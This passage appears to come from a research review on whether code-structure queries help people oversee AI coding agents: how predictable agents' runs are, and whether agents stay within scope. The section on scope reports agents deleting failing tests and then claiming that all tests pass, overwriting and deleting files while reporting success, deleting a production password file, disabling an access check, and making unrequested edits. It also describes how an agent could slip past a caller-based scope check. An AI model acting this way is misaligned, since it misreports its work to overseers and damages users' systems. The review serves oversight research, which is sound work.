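The benefit also depends on the names in the code. In another test, the agent had to list every call to a given function. In the hono project, only 7% of grep-based answers for `parseAccept` were correct, and the language server helped a great deal. For `decodeBase64`, every grep-based answer was correct and the language server made no difference. Across the hono functions, the agent used 12% fewer tokens with the language server than with grep, but in the Python library it used 19% more. A caller query might save tokens for the shop's `charge()` function, whose name is a common word, but it would save less for a distinctive name such as `complete_order`.

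Answers can be too short or too long. The language server in these tests returned only file names and line numbers, so the agent had to open each file to see the call. When the researcher added the line containing each reference and two lines on either side, the number of file reads in a renaming task fell from 15.2 to 3.2, and token use fell by 19%. CodeGraph's answers in Claude Code were too long, with thousands of tokens of source code. For `charge()`, a good answer would probably give three function names, their locations and the line in each that makes the call.

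Even a well-designed answer saves nothing if the agent then runs the same searches it would have run without it, as MiniMax did with CodeGraph. *LARGER* (2026) tests another way to combine text search with a code graph, and concludes that how an agent's tools integrate the graph matters more than access to it. In its tests, two graph-based agents did worse at localization than the best agents without a graph.

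### Fewer steps, with more text in each

A person skimming a log one tool call at a time would have less to go through in Bhola and colleagues' runs with the index. They would also have fewer calls to check in Claude Code's runs with CodeGraph, about 19 per task on Verified instead of 26, but each would take more reading because the average output per call rose from about 320 tokens to 777. A monitoring model that processes the whole log would save almost nothing, because the total number of tokens hardly changed. Codebase-Memory reduced both the number of calls and the text per call, with some loss of accuracy. None of these studies measured how long it takes to check a run.

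With longer answers, an agent also receives code more often without opening its file. If one query returns the full source of all three callers of `charge()`, the log has no separate reads to show which callers the agent picked and in what order.

Ease of oversight also depends on which agent does the exploring. When Claude Code stopped using subagents, its total number of model calls fell by about 20%, but the main agent made roughly as many as before. An overseer who reads only the main conversation would therefore have about as many turns to follow, but would see the code the agent relied on rather than only a subagent's summary. CodeGrep shortens the main agent's log by moving part of the search into another agent, so an overseer who wants to know why a file is on the list has to read a second log.

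## Do structured queries make exploration more predictable?

Foraging theory predicts that structured queries will make an agent's repeated runs of a task more alike, which would help an overseer notice an unusual one. Many researchers have measured how much these runs vary, but hardly any have changed the search tool to see if the variation shrinks.

### Three meanings of predictable

"Predictable" can mean that an agent gets the same result on every run, that it takes the same path, or that an observer could guess its next step. An agent can have one of these properties without the others. Ten runs might all fix `charge()` correctly but open different files. An agent might always open the battery code first, even though nobody would guess that step from the task.

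| Meaning | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Same result | Variance in success when the agent repeats a task |
| Same path | Edit distance between the action sequences of two runs |
| Guessable next step | Share of steps that follow a link visible in the log |

Edit distance is the smallest number of actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into another. The result depends on what counts as the same action. Two runs that both use grep and then open four files may have searched for different words and read different code. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore separately measures whether runs call the same tools and whether they pass them the same arguments. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also separates how often an agent takes each action from the order it takes them in, and notes that varying sequences make compliance audits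 harder.

### How much runs vary with ordinary tools

Agents vary a good deal even when the task stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, ten times per setup. Within each setup, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They also tried a temperature of zero, which should make a model choose the same words every time, but the scores still varied, and one model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

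Runs of the same task usually split within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, the model had to add a feature to Django's `Paginator` class, and its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file with ripgrep and later put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. The split came before either run had searched, so a different search tool couldn't have prevented it. At best, a tool could have made the runs converge again by giving both the same list of functions to read.

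The files an agent reads may vary more than its final result. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents repeated each task ten times on the same code, and the number of files they read varied even more than the number of tokens they used.

The choice of model also affects how predictable exploration is. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models the same shell-only harness and ran each five times on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The standard deviation in the number of steps was 17.7% of the average for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. An overseer who wants consistent runs may therefore gain more from changing the model than from changing the search tool.

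### Links written into the code

The most detailed test of structure and stability is in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, by Lin, Zhou and colleagues. They computed the links between functions in advance and wrote them into the source files as comments. In the shop's code, a comment might look like this:

```python
# function charge
# used by: complete_order, renew, settle
def charge(order):
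```

Codex then searched the files with ripgrep as usual, so the comments appeared among its results. Its prompt didn't mention the comments. The researchers turned off editing and testing, so the agent's only task was to find the functions to change.

The experiment compared four variants. One had no comments, and another had comments for basic links in both directions, such as calls, imports and inheritance. The dense variant added links for settings and data flow, and the last kept only incoming links, such as "called by". Success again means that the top five guesses included every function that needed changing.

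| Variant | Success, Lite | Tool calls, Lite | Success, Verified | Tool calls, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 83.2% | 35.3 | 61.9% | 42.4 |
| Basic links | 85.4% | 33.7 | 63.1% | 40.9 |
| Dense links | 85.4% | 38.6 | 62.9% | 41.6 |
| Incoming links only | 82.4% | 55.0 | 63.3% | 41.7 |

With basic links, the agent was slightly more accurate and made about one and a half fewer tool calls per task, but used 9% to 10% more input tokens. Dense links used even more tokens and did not help the agent find more functions on Lite. When the agent had only incoming links, it needed far more calls on Lite, apparently because the comments no longer showed where to go next.

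One Django task illustrates how the comments can change the agent's path. Django's debugging page crashed on a certain kind of error when it should have shown a "404 not found" report. Without comments, the agent searched for "resolve", got 83 matches, read a function called `URLResolver.resolve` and ended up in an unrelated file. With comments, the agent saw that `response_for_exception` used the code it was reading, went straight to that function's file and found the code that handled the crash. It ran 28.6% fewer searches but used twice as many input tokens. An overseer could explain the second path by pointing to the comment, while the first depended on which of the 83 matches the model happened to pick. But the researchers chose this case as an illustration, and it doesn't show whether ten runs with comments would all take the second path.

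### Did the results become more stable?

Lin and colleagues ran the agent ten times on 50 tasks from each benchmark, with and without basic links. They conclude that the comments roughly halve run-to-run variance, but on Lite the standard deviation of the success rate, not the variance, fell by about half, from 0.0429 to 0.0223.

That figure describes how much the average over 50 tasks moved between runs. An overseer usually cares about one task, and the improvement there was much smaller. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the variance of its result is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. The mean per-task variance on Lite fell from 0.0726 without comments to 0.0626 with them, or 14%, so the share of run pairs on the same task that ended differently fell from about 15% to 13%.

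The two measures should be closely related. If luck on one task doesn't affect another, the variance of the average score is the mean per-task variance divided by the number of tasks:

SD of the average score = √(mean per-task variance / 50)

| Lite, 50 tasks run ten times | No comments | Basic links |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per-task variance | 0.0726 | 0.0626 |
| SD implied by that variance | 0.038 | 0.035 |
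| SD reported | 0.0429 | 0.0223 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the true value were 0.035, the estimate would fall between about 0.019 and 0.051 in 95% of such experiments. Both reported figures lie in that range, so the apparent halving on Lite could be mostly chance.

On Verified, the mean per-task variance fell from 0.0916 to 0.0832 with comments, but the drop wasn't significant (p ≈ 0.11). The reported standard deviation for the top ten guesses fell from 0.040 to 0.018. The per-task variance with comments implies a standard deviation of about 0.041, and luck alone can't easily explain why the reported one is less than half that.

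The choice of tasks makes the results harder to generalize. The researchers first picked tasks on which the agents with and without basic links had different results, then filled the remaining places at random. Such differences are more likely on borderline tasks, which an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and these can account for most of an agent's variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A sample with extra borderline tasks will make any agent look less stable than it is overall, and leaves more room for a tool to help.

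Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between their Lite sample and the full benchmark (p = 0.609), but a test on 50 tasks can easily miss a real difference. Without comments, the agent succeeded on 74.0% of the sample and 83.2% of all Lite tasks. The corresponding figures for Verified were 43.0% and 61.9%.

The repeats also suggest that much of the gain in accuracy may have been luck. On the full Lite benchmark, the agent with basic links solved six more tasks than the other agent. If the 50-task sample included every task that only one of the two agents solved, as the selection method suggests, that lead would be 12 percentage points on the sample. Over ten repeats, the lead averaged 3.2 points, or between one and two tasks.

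### Did the agent take more predictable steps?

The researchers report that the average edit distance between action sequences from different tasks fell from 9.17 to 8.51 with basic links. This suggests that the agent followed a more uniform routine across tasks, though some of the drop may come from the runs being shorter. The comparison doesn't show whether ten attempts at the `charge()` fix would open the same files. Testing that would require comparing repeated runs of each task, which the released traces may make possible.

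The researchers measured how often a step followed a visible link. They called a step structural if the agent opened something that a comment had mentioned, and lexical if the ordinary text had mentioned it. With basic links on Lite, 16.3% of steps were structural, 16.2% were lexical, and 23.6% were at least one of the two, so 8.9% were both.

| Where the text had mentioned the agent's next stop | Lite, no comments | Lite, basic links | Verified, no comments | Verified, basic links |
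|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a comment | 0% | 7.4% | 0% | 6.5% |
| In a comment and ordinary text | 0% | 8.9% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Only in ordinary text | 17.8% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 5.6% |
| In neither | 82.2% | 76.4% | 85.3% | 79.1% |

More than half of the structural steps on Lite went to places that the ordinary text also mentioned, so the agent might have taken them anyway. The comments raised the total share of steps with a visible lead by about six percentage points on each benchmark, but more than three-quarters of steps still had none.

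This measure probably understates what an overseer could guess, because it seems to be based only on what the agent saw at the previous step. Suppose a caller query returns `complete_order`, `renew` and `settle`, and the agent opens them in that order. Just before opening `renew`, the agent read `complete_order`, which may not mention `renew`, but anyone who had seen the list would expect that step. A better measure would compare each step with everything the agent had seen so far.

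Agents with structural tools don't always move along structural links. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people at reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The agents could look up cross-references between functions. Yet in a typical session by one of the three strongest models, 82% of moves between functions in one program and 74% in another went to a function with no direct call link to the previous one. For the ten best human participants, the figures were 7% and 31%.

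Agents and people read a similar share of the functions, but the agents rarely went back to one. Both programs were small enough for an agent to read nearly everything, so it had little need to follow links. An overseer who expected the agents to move like human analysts would have guessed most of their steps wrong. As with the comments, though, some jumps might look reasonable to someone who had seen an earlier list of functions.

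### Why hubs weaken the effect

Hubs, the functions or files with the most links, can lead an agent to almost any part of the code. Suppose 300 functions in the shop's code call `log_event()`, which records what the program does. A text search for that name returns 300 calls. If comments list outgoing links, each caller also gets a comment that mentions `log_event`, and the search returns another 300 lines. The agent is then more likely to read the logging code, whatever the bug is. Keeping only incoming links avoids this repetition, because one long comment above `log_event()` lists all the callers.

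Hubs also make a visible link less useful for predicting an agent's next step. An onlooker guessing at random which caller the agent is about to open has a one-in-three chance of being right if there are three callers and a one-in-300 chance if there are 300, but both steps count equally as following a link. A query tool keeps its links out of the source files, so it doesn't clutter text search, but listing 300 callers makes the agent's choice no easier to predict. The tool would help more if it ranked the callers by their relevance to the task.

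Lin and colleagues suggest that the comments stabilized results less on Verified because its projects have more hubs, which they define as functions with more than ten links. They report that hubs make up 23% of functions in the Verified projects and 8% in the Lite projects. They recommend incoming links only for projects with many hubs. This seems reasonable, but the evidence is thin, since the variant with incoming links beat basic links on Verified by 0.2 percentage points, or about one task in 500.

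Verified also has a larger share of tasks that required changing more than one function (36%, compared with 16% in Lite), which could itself make results less stable. The division by project size is unclear too, because the researchers give Django 367,000 lines in one place but group the Django case with projects of 10,000 to 50,000 lines in another.

### Repeated runs with a query tool

In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) gave Claude Code a query tool instead of comments. The tool takes a file and returns the files that import it, the files it imports, and those linked to it through classes. The agent attempted 30 tasks on a small Python web application, with three runs planned for each task in each setup. In one setup, the agent received a list of files ranked by BM25, a text-ranking formula, instead of the tool.

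The table gives the average share of necessary files that the agent opened or edited, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Type of task | Ordinary tools | Ranked file list | Query tool | Runs that used the query tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords lead to the files | 90.0% (20.3) | 100% (0.0) | 88.9% (21.2) | 6 of 27 |
| Import links lead to the files | 79.7% (20.6) | 85.1% (17.7) | 76.4% (19.7) | 0 of 30 |
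| Only hidden dependencies lead to the files | 76.2% (23.6) | 78.2% (22.9) | 99.4% (3.6) | 31 of 31 |

For hidden dependencies, the query tool nearly eliminated the variation. For example, adding a parameter to a base class can affect a distant file that creates objects from related classes but shares no words with the request. The tool returned that file directly, while the agent often missed it with text search.

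This is the best evidence here that a query tool can make an agent's coverage more consistent, but it has several weaknesses. The standard deviations combine differences between tasks with differences between repeats, so they don't measure run-to-run variance alone. An average of 99.4% also leaves little room for variation. The ranked list, which uses no structural links, had no variation on keyword tasks. The prompt also told the agent to call the query tool first and read every file it returned, so the gain comes partly from that instruction.

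The agent ignored the instruction to use the tool in 58% of the runs where the tool was available. On keyword tasks, it used the tool in some runs and not in others. An optional query tool can therefore introduce another difference between runs, at least until the harness requires the agent to call it. Paipuru got the agent to use the tool in every run on the hidden-dependency tasks by moving the instruction into a checklist at the end of the prompt.

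### Finding where two runs part

An overseer can automatically compare two runs of the same task. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first converts each action into a standard form with a type, a target and an outcome. The program then finds the longest series of matching actions that appears in both runs in the same order, even if other actions come in between. The runs differ in the actions left unmatched.

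Here are two possible text-search runs of the `charge()` fix, aligned this way. The searches match because the program compares which part of the project the agent searched, not the exact search pattern.

| Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|
| Read `billing/payment.py` | Read `billing/payment.py` |
| Search the project for `charge` | Search the project for `charge(` |
| Open `devices/power.py` | – |
| Open `shop/checkout.py` | Open `shop/checkout.py` |
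| Open `subscriptions/renewal.py` | – |
| Open `invoices/settle.py` | Open `invoices/settle.py` |
| Edit `charge()` | Edit `charge()` |

The edit distance is two, because the second run lacks two actions. Skipping the battery code was harmless, but skipping `subscriptions/renewal.py` meant missing a caller. The alignment weights both gaps equally, so an overseer still has to judge which one matters. A list of callers would quickly show which, even if neither agent had used one.

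Shu and colleagues collected 2,500 runs from five combinations of harness and model on SWE-bench Verified, and aligned failed runs with successful runs of the same tasks. Failed runs typically first diverged from successful ones in their choice of function about 20 steps before they ended. That could give an overseer time to step in, although a divergence doesn't prove the run will fail.

Different file choices were a poor warning sign, and an overseer who treated every departure from a reference run as suspicious would get many false alarms. Codex and OpenCode, both using GPT-5.4, diverged in their file choices in 93% of comparisons, while Claude Code and OpenCode, both using Opus 4.6, diverged in 18.6%. Successful runs can also differ greatly in length. Claude Code solved one task in 10 steps, while OpenCode with another model took 49.

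These comparisons involve different agents and don't vary the search tool, so they can't show whether structured queries make runs more alike. The same method could test that by aligning repeated runs with and without a caller query. The method is less useful for everyday oversight, because developers usually run an agent only once and have no other run to compare it with.

### When the agent is predictably wrong

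Consistent exploration often goes with correct answers. In Mehta's main experiment, four models each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions required combining facts from several passages. On questions where a model took at most two different paths across its ten runs, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. On questions where it took four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Part of this difference arises because easy questions produce both consistent paths and correct answers.

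But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model, was also the most likely to be consistently wrong. 61% of its errors came on questions where it had taken at most two paths, compared with 25% for Llama. Disagreement between runs was also least useful for detecting Claude's errors. Low variance can also reflect poor performance. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tested whether agents could improve qualities of code such as efficiency, some agents got similar scores every time because they consistently achieved little.

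A call graph that omits the settings line `on_renewal: charge` could cause the same problem, because every run that relied on the graph might miss the same route. An overseer who treats agreement between runs as confirmation would then be more confident in the fix without good reason. Text-search runs vary more, so one of them might open the settings file and reveal the gap.

For someone trying to improve an agent, though, repeatable mistakes are easier to fix. Lin and colleagues point out that the missing step is easy to see when two failed runs follow the same path, while runs that fail in different ways must each be investigated separately. For example, a harness that ran a text search after every caller query would catch the missing settings line in every run. A reviewer who sees only one run can't tell whether its path is typical, and needs an independent check of the callers either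 way.

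## Do structured queries keep agents within the scope of the task?

An agent can explore the same way every time and still do things the user never asked for. Two large benchmarks from 2026 measure how often this happens. Only one tested tools that look up dependencies, and it tested them together with several other changes, so the evidence about search tools is again indirect.

### Four kinds of scope failure

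| Failure | Example from the `charge()` fix | Could a search tool affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading too little | The agent never opens `settle`, one of the three callers | Yes, because a caller query lists it |
| Reading too much | The agent opens a file of customer records | Partly, by making broad searches unnecessary |
| Editing beyond the request | The agent changes the battery code | Only if the agent misunderstood how the code fits together |
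| Running unrequested commands | The agent installs a package or pushes its change to a shared server | Hardly |

An agent that reads too little breaks no rule, but it has to guess what its edit will affect. An agent that reads too much may see data it doesn't need. For example, searching the whole project for "charge" prints every matching line, including those in any exported customer records. A query for the callers of a "charge" function can return just their names and locations, so the agent gets its answer without seeing those records, though it can still read them through the shell.

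Many unrequested edits have nothing to do with how the agent searches the code. In a worked example from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a user wants a date-parsing bug fixed in `parser.py`. The agent fixes it, then reformats the whole file, renames three helper functions, deletes two failing tests and changes a setting that affects the whole team's automated tests. It reports that all tests pass and doesn't mention the deletions. Better knowledge of the code's structure wouldn't have prevented any of this.

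### How often agents read the wrong files

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 7,400 small tasks from 115 real projects. In each task, the agent has to write a missing function, move a function, delete a file, or run or test existing code. The researchers gave 1,000 of the tasks to each of ten combinations of harness and model. Three harnesses (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno) each ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen coding model, and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

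The benchmark has 11 measures. The table shows the lowest and highest failure rates among the ten combinations.

| Failure | Writing functions | Managing files | Running or testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 0–58.5% | 0–20.0% | 0–1.0% |
| Changed surrounding code or imports | 0.2–21.5% | 3.5–17.5% | 0–3.5% |
| Changed a function's parameters | 0–3.3% | 0–4.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Changed existing code or documentation in a function | 2.2–59.3% | 3.5–38.0% | 0–3.5% |
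| Created an unrequested file | 0–10.3% | 0–6.5% | 2.5–79.0% |
| Read too few or too many files | 21.7–33.3% | 18.5–67.5% | 51.0–98.5% |
| Changed an unrelated file | 0–3.2% | 0–21.5% | 0–30.0% |
| Deleted the wrong file | 0–0.5% | 3.5–24.0% | 0–3.5% |
| Changed the environment unnecessarily | 0–10.0% | 1.0–15.5% | 0.5–53.0% |
| Used excessive resources | 0–35.2% | 0–14.5% | 0–19.0% |
| Did not complete the task | 1.0–70.8% | 2.0–90.0% | 0.5–98.0% |

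The reading rates for function-writing tasks look fairly low because only a third of those tasks required the agent to look at other files. On that third, the three harnesses with detailed results failed 65% to 100% of the time.

To check whether an agent read the right files, a model compares the agent's log with a list of files. The run fails if the agent skipped any file on the list or read any file not on it. The model agreed with human annotators in 96.5% of cases, so its verdicts are probably sound, but they don't show which of the two failures was more common. Do and colleagues mostly describe missed files. One agent had to move the function `null_stemmer` and update the code that depended on it, but it read only two of the five relevant files. A query for references to `null_stemmer` should have found the other three.

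This measure may favor structured queries, as may View B, the stricter file count from SuperCoder's evaluation. Under the judging model's instructions for OpenHands, a file counts as read if the agent greps it, but not if its path is only mentioned. A reference query needs to return only the path.

An agent can read the right files and still take the wrong action. In one set of tasks, the agent had to find and delete a misplaced file, which had broken imports. GPT-5 in smolagents failed the reading measure in only 2% of these tasks, but in 92% of them it deleted a file it should have kept.

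### Edits that nobody requested

The highest rate of unrequested edits was 59.3%, but these edits were fairly minor. When the task was to write a function, the measure compared only the function's documentation, so the agents had reworded descriptions that they should have left alone.

Other cases were more serious. A user asked an agent to test a function in boto, a library for Amazon's cloud services, and the agent changed two of the library's source files to get its test to run. Another agent, which only had to run a function, overwrote a source file with dummy content, ran the function, deleted the file while cleaning up and reported success. Each agent was trying to get past an obstacle that a list of callers wouldn't have removed.

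In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) traced unnecessary edits back to the steps that produced them. They collected 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI. For each block of changed code, they undid the change and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unnecessary.

On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the code blocks in an average agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in developers' patches. Under a broader definition of "needed", however, developers' patches had the smaller unneeded share. Most of the agents' unneeded code came from steps where the agent was writing or refining its fix. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from exploration or debugging steps.

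So a better search tool would probably do little to reduce over-editing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Goel and colleagues attributed each block to the last step that wrote it. If a misleading search caused a bad edit later, the edit would be attributed to the fix rather than the search. They also left out failed runs, which might show a different pattern.

### What CODE-KIT's tools do

Do and colleagues also built CODE-KIT, a set of tools and rules meant to prevent these failures. Two of its five tools expose dependencies. `find_reference_files` lists the files that refer to a function, and `find_local_import_dependencies` lists the project files that a file imports directly. The other three make narrow edits. One replaces the body of a single function, another removes a function, and the third extracts a function so the agent can move it.

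CODE-KIT also has 12 written rules, including one to limit changes to what the task requires. Before each task, a separate model picks the rules and tools that seem relevant.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CODE-KIT lowered the average of the 11 failure rates by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. The researchers also tested the rules alone, all five tools without the rules, and Progent, an existing system that blocks forbidden file operations.

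| Setup | Reading failures, smolagents | Reading failures, OpenHands | Average of all measures, smolagents | Average of all measures, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 52.2% | 59.9% | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Rules only | 39.3% | 56.1% | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| All five tools | 43.7% | 56.7% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Progent | 56.8% | 57.8% | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| CODE-KIT | 20.7% | 43.5% | 6.1% | 12.3% |

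Fewer reading failures account for about 43% of the total improvement in smolagents and a quarter of it in OpenHands. No test isolated the two dependency tools, so their share of this reduction is unknown. The rules alone, including one to inspect relevant files and local dependencies, reduced reading failures slightly more than the five tools did.

Do and colleagues credit the combination, and above all the choice of a few suitable tools for each task. With all five tools available at once, smolagents failed to complete 52.6% of its tasks, up from 32.1%. In one run, the task only required deleting files, but the agent kept using the function-writing tool until it ran out of steps.

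The selection step may not work as well outside the benchmark. According to its instructions, phrases such as "under the context of" suggest the agent will need other files, and the benchmark's requests contain that phrase.

The reading failures also depended on the model and the type of task.

| Reading failures without and with CODE-KIT | Writing functions | Managing files | Running or testing code |
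|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, Gemini | 32.5% → 13.7% | 64.0% → 10.5% | 60.0% → 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini | 33.3% → 21.0% | 49.0% → 33.5% | 97.5% → 76.0% |
| smolagents, Qwen | 32.8% → 19.3% | 48.5% → 47.0% | 90.0% → 42.5% |
| OpenHands, Qwen | 23.5% → 14.0% | 55.5% → 51.0% | 74.0% → 34.0% |

The rate fell in all 12 comparisons, which is encouraging. But it barely fell with Qwen in the middle column, which includes moving functions between files, the task the reference lookup is meant for.

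Some of the remaining failures came from the tools. The import tool lists only direct imports, and Do and colleagues suspect that agents treated the list as complete and read no further. None of the five tools restricts the commands an agent can run. On the running and testing tasks, smolagents with Gemini made unnecessary changes to its environment more often with CODE-KIT (16%) than without it (11%).

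Agents could also ignore the narrow editing tools and use OpenHands' file editor or shell. Do and colleagues conclude that the harness must enforce a task's permissions across every tool. Progent's results suggest that permissions and search tools address different problems. Blocking forbidden file operations prevents certain edits, but it had no consistent effect on reading failures.

### The wording of the task and the choice of harness

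Qu and colleagues tested the harness and the wording of the request more directly, in about 7,500 runs on 500 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obviously junk, but one, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the service's production passwords. Three of the four agents in the researchers' illustration deleted it. A caller query wouldn't help here, because a call graph doesn't include password files, and an empty result could make the file look safe to delete.

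The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, which differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorized. They measured how often Claude Code overstepped in each version.

| Model in Claude Code | With the statement | Without the statement |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the request, the files and the distractions. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that didn't indicate the scope and 11.8% of those that stated it explicitly, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The result for the 76 pairs is also somewhat unstable. When the researchers regenerated the scenarios, MiniMax's rate without the statement of scope fell from 21.1% to 6.6%. Stating the scope probably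 helps and takes almost no effort, but it is unlikely to prevent every violation.

The harness made a bigger difference. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, while OpenHands did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, so doing less work doesn't explain its lower rate.

Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to permissions and say OpenHands asks before continuing. But they had turned off confirmation prompts for OpenHands, as they had for Claude Code and Codex, so its low rates can't come from a person approving each action. Its instructions or built-in tools might explain them. In Do and colleagues' tests, however, OpenHands with Gemini changed its environment unnecessarily in 53% of the running and testing tasks.

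These results only partly support the view that the harness's permissions and defaults matter more than the search tool. The harnesses differed in many ways, including their search tools, and the researchers never changed the search tool on its own. Still, the actions they counted suggest that the search tool would matter little. Common violations included changing configuration, exposing personal data, weakening security checks and deleting too much during a cleanup, and a list of callers has little bearing on most of these.

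### A scope check for `charge()`

Even if structured queries don't keep an agent within its task, an overseer could use them to detect when it strays. A simple check would allow edits to the function the user named and its direct callers, and flag everything else:

1. Before the agent starts, query the callers of `charge()`. The result is `complete_order`, `renew` and `settle`.
2. Save these three functions and `charge()` as the allowed set.
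3. After each edit, find the function that contains the changed lines.
4. If that function isn't in the allowed set, or the lines aren't in a function, flag the edit.

The harness has to run the query before the agent makes any edits. Otherwise, an agent could bring any function into scope by adding a call to `charge()` inside it.

| Edit | Result of the check | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|
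| Make `charge()` raise an error | Allowed | Yes |
| Handle the error in `renew` | Allowed | Yes |
| Handle the error around `battery.charge()` in `devices/power.py` | Flagged | Yes |
| Add a line to the settings file | Flagged | No |
| Add a test for declined cards | Flagged | No |
| Rewrite the rest of `renew` in a different style | Allowed | No |

With the flag on `devices/power.py`, an overseer can see without reading the whole patch that the agent has confused the battery function with the payment function.

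The flag on the settings file is a false alarm. The line `on_renewal: charge` makes the program also call `charge()` through a route that the call graph misses. A declined card would now crash that route, so the agent adds a setting that specifies what the program does if the charge fails. The fix needs this edit, but the check can't distinguish it from the unrequested settings change in the `parser.py` example.

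New tests would cause even more false alarms. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of agents' successful patches on SWE-bench Verified edited a test file, so a practical check would have to allow new tests but still flag deleted ones.

The check also misses edits that exceed the task but stay inside the allowed functions, such as the rewrite of `renew`. In Qu and colleagues' "unauthorized" scenario, the agent disabled an access check that wrapped the function under test. A rule that allows edits to closely linked code might well have permitted that change.

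### When everything is in scope

Suppose the user asks for a change to `format_price()`, which has 200 callers in a project of 400 functions. The check would allow edits to just over half of the functions. An agent that fixed a rounding error in `format_price()` and then rewrote the login page would pass if the login page calls `format_price()`. The check would raise few flags, and an overseer might take that as a sign that the agent had stayed within scope.

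Hubs like this are common in real projects. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) used import graphs to measure how much of a project depends on each module, directly or indirectly, counting each directory as a module. In FastAPI, a popular Python web framework, an edit to the core package reaches 177 of the 195 modules, or 91%, but an edit to the median module reaches only that module. An overseer would therefore learn a lot from a reach-based check on most edits to FastAPI, but almost nothing from one on edits to its core.

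Tiwari and colleagues sensibly require more evidence when an edit has a wide reach. Their tool, also called Assay, requires passing tests for an ordinary change. For a hub, it also requires a scan for leaked passwords, an independent review and a person's approval. An edit to FastAPI's core requires all of these. The tool blocked all nine kinds of cheating the researchers scripted, but they haven't yet tested it with a model doing the work. It also doesn't determine which edits an agent may make.

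Another way to handle hubs is to consider the kind of change the agent is making. Fixing a rounding error in `format_price()` seldom requires changes to its callers, so the check could allow edits to that function alone. *CodePlan* (2023) uses similar rules to work out which code may need to change next. When an edit changes a method's body, its rule adds the method's callers only if the edit modifies an object that code outside the method can also use. Taken literally, however, this rule would miss the callers of `charge()`, because raising an error doesn't modify such an object.

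For configuration files, the check could use text as well as structure. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) combines links between pieces of code with a measure of how similar their text is. In a small demonstration on payment software, each method found affected code that the other missed. A similar check might connect the line `on_renewal: charge` to the fix, but it could also connect the battery code to it. *BTAE* (2026) marks its list of affected code as incomplete whenever its parser has a blind spot. An overseer who saw that warning would have some reason to doubt a flag on the settings file.

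### Setting the scope in advance

*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on setting the scope before an agent edits anything. Eun, Lee and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't have permission to edit a file just because the file is relevant to the task. Their Boundary Contracts sort files into those the agent may edit, those it should only inspect, those the task requires and those it must leave alone. In the shop's code, a contract might allow edits to the files containing `charge()` and its callers, require a test and forbid changes to the code that connects to the bank.

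A separate agent writes each contract, using prepared notes on which files usually change together, what recurring types of change involve, and which maintenance rules apply. The notes include links between files, but the contract isn't based on a call graph alone.

Eun and colleagues gave a Codex-based agent 40 tasks in a company's codebase of more than 2,900 files, once with contracts and once without.

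| Result over 40 tasks | Without contracts | With contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits the agent missed | 62 | 34 |
| Patches that met every requirement | 9 | 18 |

With contracts, the agent made fewer unnecessary edits and also missed fewer necessary ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from editing less. Some of it came from the contracts pointing the agent to the right files. But on the 21 tasks where the agent edited at least one of the same files with and without a contract, the contracts reduced unnecessary edits from 29 to 9.

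This pilot used one codebase and one run per task in each condition, and the researchers judged the patches without running the project's full test suite. Some runs failed because the contract was too narrow. The contracts were also only advisory, so the agent could still edit a protected file.

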